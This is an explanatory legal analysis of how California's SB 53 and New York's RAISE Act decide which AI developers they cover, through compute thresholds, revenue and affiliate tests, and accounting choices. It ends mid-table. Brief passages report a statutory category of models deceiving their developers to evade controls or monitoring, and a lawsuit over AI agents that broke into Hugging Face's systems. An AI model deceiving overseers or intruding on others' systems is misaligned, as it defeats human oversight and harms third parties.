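# Revenue and compute-spending tests for AI developers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

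## What do the two laws require, and of whom?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) cover developers of the AI models that take the most computation to train. Both laws require these developers to publish certain facts about their models, report serious accidents to a state agency, and speak truthfully about the dangers. Neither law forbids any kind of model or gives a regulator the power to approve or refuse a release. A developer's obligations depend on how much computation went into its model and how large the company is.

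Both laws address "catastrophic risk". The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definition almost word for word. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Most of what people argue about in AI policy, such as bias, privacy or the effect of chatbots on children, therefore falls outside both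 laws.

### Dates, agencies and federal preemption

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. That version sorted developers by their spending on training compute. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment, S8828, which replaced that text with one modelled closely on California's. The New York duties begin on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only SB 53 is in effect.

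In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and the Attorney General sues for any penalties. In New York, they go to a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers, and the state's Attorney General again seeks the main penalties. The New York office has broader powers. It can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, whereas the California agency can make rules under SB 53 only to accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

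As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides either law. The past year's attempts to override them consist of an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a revised outline on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive.

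### The model test

Both laws define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. This covers the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, but not a program that only reads X-rays. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, which are the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs as it adjusts the model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

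The count includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model exceeds the 10^26 threshold even though neither stage would do so alone.

It is less clear whose compute counts when a company further trains another developer's model. The compute clause adds the original training run to the modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could mean that the company must count the first developer's compute as well as its own. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own compute counts. The narrower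 reading seems more natural, but both are possible under the text.

Both laws define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model, with the intention of using enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that starts a training run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer on the first day, whatever its revenue, even if it later abandons the run a quarter of the way through. Neither definition includes a date on which the status lapses.

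Few duties apply early in a training run, because most attach to frontier models and a partly trained model may not be one yet. California's whistleblower rules are the exception because they define catastrophic risk and safety incidents in terms of foundation models generally. If the employer is a frontier developer, the rules cover concerns about a model that has not reached 10^26 operations, or never will.

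New York's Act adds a geographical limit by applying only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research.

### Two tiers of duties

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers must meet all the requirements that apply to other frontier developers, as well as many additional ones.

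| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having grounds to believe, that one occurred |
| Warning to a suitable authority of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
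| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection for safety staff | All frontier developers | Yes | Not in the Act |
| Published risk framework, with a yearly review | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes, "in detail" |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
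| Summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule that the regulator agrees to |
| Anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | Large frontier developers | Yes | Not in the Act |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Large frontier developers | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
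| Share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer could probably assemble it from its product pages. Both laws also accept a model card, the technical summary that AI companies commonly publish with a release, if it contains the same items. None of these items concerns danger, so a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million can release a model without publishing whether it tested for catastrophic risk or what it found.

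The duty to report incidents is also narrower than its name suggests. Both laws define four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the last kind can occur before anyone is harmed. If a model escaped its test environment and did moderate damage to another company's servers without deceiving its developer, the incident would arguably not have to be reported.

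The central document for large developers is the "frontier AI framework", a published account of how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must address ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally before release. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statutes largely let developers decide the substance, including their own thresholds, but developers must then comply with what they wrote. The laws therefore go beyond disclosure by making a voluntary safety policy enforceable. This also gives cautious company lawyers some reason to keep the framework vague, which New York may partly counter by requiring it to describe the company's practices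 "in detail".

The internal-use reports cover unreleased models. If a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk of a model that its own staff or software agents use, it has to send the state a summary, which is exempt from disclosure under public-records requests. Smaller frontier developers have no equivalent duty, however capable their unreleased models are.

New York's disclosure statement has no counterpart in California. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. The developer must also name three contacts for official inquiries, and must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless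 it has a current statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This comes close to a licence, although the Act lists no grounds on which the office could reject a complete filing. The Act divides the costs into "pro rata shares", which could mean equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which developers count themselves as large.

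### Who can be fined

The size test also determines who can be fined, because the penalty clauses in both laws apply to a "large frontier developer". Section 22757.15 of SB 53 covers four failings: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Section 1427 of the RAISE Act covers the same four failings, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

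Suppose two companies, one with revenue of $600 million last year and the other with $400 million, each release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and publish no transparency report. The basic duties bind both companies, so both have broken both laws (assuming that New York's is in force), but only the company with $600 million in revenue is exposed to a penalty under these clauses.

New York also has a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the office in the Department of Financial Services can impose after a hearing on "any person" who operates without a current disclosure statement or leaves false information in one uncorrected. Despite that broad phrase, the penalty probably does not apply to small developers, because it depends on a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

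Other law still applies to the smaller companies, more so in California, where one route is a whistleblower suit. SB 53 added Labor Code provisions that bar frontier developers of any size from retaliating against a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior. The terms favour the employee, who has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A court can award legal fees and order interim relief, which stays in force during an appeal. But "covered employee" means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, perhaps a handful of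 people at a small laboratory. A successful suit also remedies the employee's treatment and does not by itself produce the missing report.

California's Unfair Competition Law is the other route, and potentially the wider one. It prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices by companies of any size, and SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law. Attorney General Rob Bonta used it on 16 November 2026 to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after agents running on its experimental models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The suit alleges, in part, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to Boone (2026), in *California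 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Private groups are also suing under the same statute. Four days before Bonta, several nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. As the title indicates, they want a court order rather than penalties.

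All of these defendants are large companies, so neither case shows what would happen to a frontier developer below the revenue line. If such a company lied about the safety of its model, the prohibition on fraudulent practices would seem to apply with or without SB 53. It is less clear whether the state could penalize a company that merely failed to publish its transparency report. The Attorney General could argue that any breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice, even if section 22757.15 sets no fine for it. The company could reply that the legislature deliberately confined penalties to large developers, and that a court should not let the state collect them under another law. The clause preserving other remedies supports the Attorney General's argument, but a judge could reasonably rule either way.

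A small frontier developer faces less legal risk in New York than in California. The RAISE Act likewise preserves remedies under other laws, but it has no whistleblower chapter, and section 1427 bars private lawsuits for violations of the Act itself.

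## How does the $500 million revenue test work?

Section 22757.11 of SB 53 classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Google clearly meets this test, but a company near the threshold may struggle to determine whether it does. The law's definitions do not explain "annual gross revenues", "control" or "person".

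"In excess of" is the only unambiguous phrase in the test. A developer with revenue of exactly $500 million is in the lower tier, and a developer with one dollar more is in the upper tier. There is no tier in between, and a company that crosses the threshold takes on every duty immediately.

### Affiliates and control

An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The developer therefore has to add the revenue of its parent, subsidiary and sister companies to its own.

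A small lab might earn $20 million a year from a coding assistant and be wholly owned by a supermarket chain with revenue of $40 billion. If the lab starts training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it becomes a large frontier developer that day, because the test counts the group's combined revenue of $40.02 billion. The duties fall on the lab. The supermarket chain is not a frontier developer because it hasn't trained a model, although it will presumably pay for the compliance work. A summary of SB 53 by the law firm Goodwin gives the $500 million figure without mentioning affiliates, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that this lab is not a large frontier developer.

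Without the affiliate rule, any large company could avoid the upper tier by training its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But the rule also combines the revenue of businesses that have little to do with each other. If "person" includes human beings, as it usually does in legislation, a lab with no revenue is a large frontier developer if its founder also controls a shipping company with revenue of $600 million. The same is true if an investment fund controls both the lab and a hotel group with similar revenue.

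It is harder to tell whether a minority investor's revenue counts. Suppose a lab has revenue of $200 million, and a chipmaker with revenue of $100 billion owns 30 percent of its shares and appoints one of its seven directors. On these facts the chipmaker probably does not control the lab, so none of the $100 billion counts and the lab stays in the lower tier. If the investment agreement for the same 30 percent stake also let the chipmaker veto the lab's budget, its choice of chief executive and its next training run, the case for control would be much stronger.

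SB 53 doesn't specify what percentage of ownership counts as control. A court might borrow from California's Corporations Code, which defines an affiliate in almost the same words and defines control as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies. By that standard, a 30 percent shareholder who can appoint most of the board has control. A shareholder with only a veto is a closer case, since the power to block decisions may not count as the power to direct them. The lab and the state could both make a reasonable argument, and the outcome would determine whether the lab has to publish a risk framework.

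The definition is also unclear about when the affiliation has to exist. Suppose the supermarket chain buys the small lab on 1 June 2027. On one reading, the lab may become large on the day the sale closes, because its new affiliate "had" revenue of $40 billion in 2026. On the other, the lab becomes large only in January 2028, because the two companies were not yet affiliated in 2026 and so had no revenue "together" that year. The first reading seems to fit the purpose of the rule better, but the lab would have to prepare before the sale.

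### What counts as revenue

The definition does not limit revenue to AI products or to sales in California. A developer that earns $30 million from its models and $480 million from an advertising business has $510 million in revenue and counts as large. A developer that earns $510 million entirely from customers in Japan also counts as large. Profit does not matter, because gross revenue is what a company takes in before subtracting its costs. A lab with $600 million in revenue and a $3 billion loss is therefore still large.

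Money from investors is generally not revenue. When a company sells new shares, ordinary accounting records the proceeds as capital, so a lab can raise $5 billion and still report no revenue. Charities, however, normally record donations as revenue, so a $600 million gift could push a nonprofit lab over the $500 million threshold.

It is also unclear whether interest counts toward the $500 million. A lab that holds $13 billion in cash at 4 percent earns $520 million a year without selling anything. Companies that are not banks usually report interest separately from revenue, and a lab would argue that the legislature meant revenue in that ordinary sense. The Attorney General could reply that "gross revenues", without further qualification, covers all income. The lab's reading seems more natural, since gross revenues usually mean the money a business earns from its customers, but the text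 does not rule out the other.

Corporate groups also face the question of whether to count sales between their own companies. Suppose a lab sells $350 million of services to the public, and its sister company's only business is renting the lab $200 million of computing power. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one business and cancel out its internal sales, would show $350 million. The word "collectively" in the definition fits either method. A court would probably prefer consolidation because it is the normal practice and avoids counting the same money twice.

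### The preceding calendar year

Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company can take in more than $500 million before it counts as "large". Suppose a lab has no revenue in 2026, releases its first frontier model in January 2027 and takes in $2 billion by the end of that year. Its sales pass $500 million in April, but it stays in the lower tier until 31 December because it had no revenue the year before. In those months it could release several more models without publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk, and the penalty clauses described above would not apply to it. On 1 January 2028 it becomes "large", and it remains so for all of 2028 even if its sales collapse.

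The lag can last well over a year. If another lab starts selling in August 2027 and takes in $90 million a month, it earns $450 million by the end of December, which keeps it in the lower tier throughout 2028. It earns $1.08 billion in 2028 and becomes a large developer in January 2029, 17 months after it began earning at a rate of more than $1 billion a year.

The revenue figures that AI companies announce are a poor guide to when they will cross the $500 million threshold. Most are "annualized", which usually means the past month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*). Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, while The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*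 puts its actual revenue for that year at $13.1 billion. Both figures come from unnamed sources, but a gap like this is expected when a company's sales rise every month. A much smaller lab with the same pattern of growth could announce annualized revenue of $800 million in December, having taken in only about $490 million over the year, and would then stay in the lower tier for the whole of the next year.

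The lag helps companies plan. A developer that plans to release a model in June can work out its tier months ahead, whereas a test based on current revenue could change its duties partway through the work. This advantage is smaller around New Year, because a company close to $500 million may not know its final figure until its accountants close the books, some weeks after the new duties have begun.

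### Gross or net sales through partners

Two companies can report different revenue from the same sales. In September 2026, for example, media outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. The Financial Times then put it at close to $50 billion as of the end of that month, citing documents shared with the company's financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

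Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. The lower figure does not mean that OpenAI lost customers. Both companies sell some of their services through cloud providers, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for one of Anthropic's models and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic can record $100 as revenue and $20 as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so it would report $80 in revenue from the same kind of sale. The developer is left with $80 under either method.

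Both methods comply with US generally accepted accounting principles. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the "principal" in the sale or an "agent". Roughly, the principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, so it records the whole price. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

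The choice makes no difference to OpenAI's position under SB 53, since its revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 was about 26 times the threshold. Near the line it could decide everything. Suppose a lab sells $290 million of services directly and another $250 million through cloud providers that keep 20 percent:

- If it records partner sales in full, its revenue is $290 million + $250 million = $540 million, and it is a large frontier developer.
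- If it records only its own share, its revenue is $290 million + $200 million = $490 million, and it is not.

How many companies this could affect depends on how much they sell through partners and how much the partners keep. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to the net method would cut the company's revenue by about 6 to 10 percent. For a lab with the same mix of sales, the choice of method would decide its tier if its revenue under the gross method were between $500 million and an upper limit of roughly $530 million (for a 6 percent cut) or $555 million (for a 10 percent cut). The lower of OpenAI's two figures is 29 percent below the higher, and a gap that large would raise the upper limit to about $700 million.

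The word "gross" in the statute may not settle the question in favour of the higher figure. In ordinary use, a company's gross revenue is its revenue before expenses, and if the company is only an agent, the cloud provider's share of the price was never the company's revenue. SB 53 does not refer to accounting standards, so a lab could not be certain that its audited figure is the legally correct one, although a court would very likely start with that figure. A lab that wanted to stay below $500 million could also rewrite its contracts so that the cloud provider becomes the principal. It would give up some control over its customers, but a company only slightly over the threshold might accept that.

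### California's other revenue tests

California has used revenue thresholds in other laws, and some of them specify details that SB 53 leaves open. The California Consumer Privacy Act is the closest in wording, covering a business with annual gross revenues above $25 million "in the preceding calendar year". The state adjusts that figure for inflation, and it has been $26.625 million since January 2025. SB 53 has no such adjustment, so inflation will slowly lower its threshold in real terms.

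The privacy act does not define gross revenues either, but it does define control. A company controls another if it holds more than half of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most of the directors, or can exercise a controlling influence over management. The last test is still vague, but it would make clear that a minority investor can have control. The privacy act also covers a business with lower revenue if it handles the personal information of enough Californians or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. SB 53 has no alternative to the revenue test for its upper tier, however many people use a developer's model.

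California's two climate disclosure laws of 2023 also use revenue thresholds. SB 253, which requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, has a threshold of $1 billion in total annual revenues. SB 261, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk, has the same $500 million threshold as SB 53. SB 261 applies to companies that do business in California, except insurers, according to the *California End of Session Report*. Both climate laws use revenue from the prior fiscal year, so a company whose accounts run from July to June, for example, doesn't have to recalculate its revenue for a calendar year.

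Neither climate law defined revenue, and companies close to the thresholds wanted to know what it meant. In December 2025, the California Air Resources Board, which implements both laws, proposed using "gross receipts" as defined in the state's tax code, a figure companies already have to calculate for their tax returns. Gross receipts cover the full amounts a business receives for goods, services and the use of its property, without subtracting the cost of what it sold. They exclude the proceeds of issuing shares and most income from managing the company's own cash.

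The same definition would clear up much of the uncertainty in SB 53. Investors' money would not count, and interest on a lab's cash reserves generally would not either. It would help less with partner sales, because someone would still have to decide whether the lab or the cloud provider had made the sale. The Board also proposed to use the lower of a company's last two fiscal years, so that the law would not apply to a company because of one unusually good year. This makes sense for climate reports from manufacturers with steady sales, but it would be a mistake for AI developers because it would add a second year to an already long lag. The lab that went from nothing to $2 billion in 2027 would not be classified as large until 2029.

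The Board could propose these definitions because the climate laws gave it the power to write regulations. No California agency has that power over SB 53's definitions. New York's office could probably use its rule-making power to explain what "control" and "gross revenues" mean in the RAISE Act. Its rules would not bind a California court, but companies would have some reason to follow them in both states.

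### How the legislature arrived at $500 million

Lawmakers began with a different test and added the revenue test late in the process. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. Fines for a first violation would have been capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations at 30 percent. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

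Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists seven rounds of amendments before it became law. The 27 March version dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. It kept a cost test, under which a "developer" was someone who had trained a foundation model with computing power that cost at least $100 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

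By 8 July the bill had gained its transparency duties, and it defined a "large developer" by compute alone, at 10^26 operations. The revenue condition came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill eight days later. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that Wiener agreed to add a condition of more than $100 million in annual gross revenues, to spare smaller startups. The committee took the number from a transparency framework that Anthropic had published on 7 July. It did not calculate what compliance would cost a company of that size, or estimate how many developers would fall above and below the threshold.

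The amendments of 2 September raised the threshold to $500 million, and further amendments three days later created the two tiers. A second analysis from the same committee, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", including removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It gives no separate reason for choosing $500 million.

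These changes did not all narrow the bill, so their order matters. The table shows how each draft would apply to three imaginary labs. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and they differ only in revenue.

| Text | Test | Lab with $50 million | Lab with $300 million | Lab with $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Covered | Covered | Covered |
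| SB 53, 27 March 2025 | At least $100 million in computing cost | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53, 8 July | More than 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53, 17 July | 10^26 operations and revenue above $100 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53, 2 September | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53, 5 September (enacted) | 10^26 operations for basic duties, and revenue above $500 million for the rest | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

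The September changes affected the lab with $300 million in revenue most. It would have had every duty under the July text, but now has only the basic ones. The lab with $50 million would have had no duties under the July text and now has the basic ones. The final law is therefore lighter than the July version for mid-sized developers and slightly heavier for the smallest.

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records a hearing on 11 September at which the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that SB 53 had returned to the committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor since July. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September by 29 to 8. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) summarizes the two tiers correctly, but it also reprints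 a statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power that the amendments had removed.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have used that power to address gaps in the revenue test, by rewriting the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations, and the legislature has to pass a new statute to change the definition. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Section 22757.14 requires the department to consider whether developers can tell in advance which tier they will be in, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The revenue test does fairly well on the first and, for most companies, on the second. It does worst on the third, because a privately held lab does not have to publish its accounts, and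 an outsider who sees only an annualized figure in the press cannot tell what the lab earned last year, whether it counted partner sales in full, or who controls the lab.

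## How did New York's compute-spending test work, and why was it replaced?

The bill that New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025 measured a developer's size by its spending on computing power, so a company with no revenue could count as a "large developer." The bill had only one tier, so large developers had every duty in it and everyone else had none. Those duties included writing a safety protocol and not deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

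The passed text, S6953-B, appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Its size test rests on these definitions:

- A frontier model is an AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost above $100 million. A model that a developer makes by knowledge distillation from such a model also counts, if its own compute cost is above $5 million.
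- A large developer is a person that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models.
- Compute cost is the cost of the computing used in a model's final training run, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".

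Knowledge distillation means using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. For example, a company might collect a large model's answers to millions of questions and train a small model to imitate them.

The first definition covered any AI model, whereas the current laws cover only general-purpose ones. For example, a system that only designed proteins would have counted if its training was large and expensive enough. The second definition exempted accredited colleges and universities when they did academic research.

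### What counted as compute cost

Because only the final training run counted, a model's compute cost could be far below the total cost of developing it. A lab might spend $40 million on small experiments, $30 million on a large run that fails, $90 million on the run that produces the finished model and $60 million on staff. The lab would have spent $220 million, but the model's compute cost would be $90 million, so it would not be a frontier model even if the final run took 2 × 10^26 operations.

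The original text did not define "final training run", and the term is ambiguous because developers now train models in stages. If a lab spends $80 million on the initial training and $40 million on reinforcement learning, the final run could mean both stages, at $120 million, or only the last, at $40 million. The first reading makes more sense, since the last stage alone does not produce the model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid the problem by expressly counting later stages.

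The test valued compute at market prices, so it treated companies that own their chips the same as companies that rent them, and a lab could not stay under the threshold by getting a large discount. A developer could calculate its compute cost before it started training, and its status did not depend on the previous year's accounts. A lab that took in $2 billion in its first year of sales would have been a large developer as soon as it finished its first frontier model, rather than the following January.

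The test's weakness was that developers assessed their own compute costs and did not have to send the assessment to anyone. The Attorney General could presumably have challenged an unreasonable figure in court, but would first have needed some reason to doubt it. The definition was generous to companies, but it did not specify which prices to average, and that choice could change the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, still thought the definition was about as clear and generous to companies as one could hope.

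### When the $100 million total mattered

Any company that had trained an undistilled frontier model automatically met the second $100 million condition, because an undistilled model counted as a frontier model only if its compute cost exceeded $100 million.

The bill's definition of a person included a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that split the cost of a $120 million model would therefore probably have counted together as one large developer, even though each had spent only $60 million.

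The total therefore mattered only to a company whose frontier models were all distilled. If each model cost $6 million, sixteen would come to $96 million and the company would have no duties. A seventeenth would bring the total to $102 million and make the company a large developer. Distilled models that cost $4 million each would not count toward the total, however many the company made.

The distillation branch had a more practical effect on companies that were already large. If a lab trained a $300 million model and then distilled it into a cheaper version for $8 million, the cheaper version also counted as a frontier model, and the lab needed a safety protocol before deploying it.

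The branch would have done less about foreign competitors than its supporters suggested. The journalist Issie Lapowsky wrote in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that legislators included it so that New York's rules would still cover a company like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation. When Hochul proposed to drop it, one of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook". But only large developers had duties, and a single distilled model with a compute cost of $6 million would have left DeepSeek more than $90 million short of being one.

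The branch would also have been hard to apply. The original model had to meet both the operations and the cost conditions, and a company that trains on another company's model outputs may not know what the original cost. A model distilled from another distilled model did not count, because the definition covered only distillation from undistilled models. The smaller model also needed "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the definition gave no standard for how similar they had to be.

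Few models would have qualified at first. In mid-2025 Zvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro model for an estimate. Its answer was that probably none qualified then, but that about six companies besides the largest labs might be distilling models at that cost by 2029. Both estimates are a chatbot's guesses, and the first is more believable.

### The price of 10^26 operations

Whether the cost condition excluded anyone depended on the price of computing. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many labs have used for training, can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large run. The cost of a run of 10^26 operations follows from that:

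- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours.
- $100 million ÷ 69.4 million chip-hours = $1.44 per chip-hour.

If H100s rented for less than $1.44 an hour, a model that took just over 10^26 operations to train would cost less than $100 million. It would not have counted as a frontier model under New York's test, although it does in California. A commenter on Zvi's post pointed this out in 2025 and suggested that the loophole would become easier to exploit as hardware got cheaper.

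So far, rental prices have moved the other way. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53 across 34 providers. IntuitionLabs found that several providers had raised their H100 list prices by October, reversing the declines of 2025, and that Amazon's cloud business was charging $6.88 an hour for an H100 on demand. The newer B200 is faster but costs more, at $9.52 an hour in late November according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

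The table applies these prices to a run of exactly 10^26 operations, assuming each chip achieves about 40 percent of the peak speed in Nvidia's specifications. Both chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones, and the bill counted every operation equally.

| Chip and precision | Useful operations per second | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
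|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 69.4 million | $2.74 (transactions) | $190 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 69.4 million | $3.53 (advertised) | $245 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 8 × 10^14 | 34.7 million | $2.74 (transactions) | $95 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 8 × 10^14 | 34.7 million | $3.53 (advertised) | $123 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 30.9 million | $9.52 | $294 million |
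| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | 15.4 million | $9.52 | $147 million |

With 16-bit numbers, every run of this size costs well over $100 million at 2026 prices, so the cost condition would have excluded nobody. For undistilled models, the New York test would then have depended only on the number of operations. Only an H100 run with 8-bit numbers costs less than $100 million, and only at the transaction price. That estimate is probably too low, since a real lab would be unlikely to get the full doubling in speed from 8-bit numbers.

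The bill called for average "published" market prices, which seems to mean advertised rates. At those rates, the 8-bit H100 run would cost $123 million and be covered by the law. But transaction-price indexes are published too, so a lab could have argued that the run cost $95 million.

The developer could also have argued about which chips to include in the average, because the text said only "cloud compute". *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the median posted price for a group of 2020–2023 chips that includes the H100 and weaker models. That median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. At those prices, the cost of the 16-bit H100 run would have risen from $94 million to $111 million, bringing the run under the law. But the Attorney General would have had a good case for using the price of the chips the developer actually trained on, because an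 average that includes weaker chips understates the price of an H100.

The commenter's worry could still prove right in the longer run, because new chips usually perform more operations per dollar. If the price of an operation fell to a quarter of the advertised H100 figure, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $61 million. A model would then have needed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million and count as a frontier model in New York, while California's threshold would have stayed at 10^26.

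### How the bill changed before it passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 27 March 2025, and two more printed versions followed on 3 and 9 June. The March version had a broader size test and imposed more duties.

| Provision | March version | 3 June version | 9 June version (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
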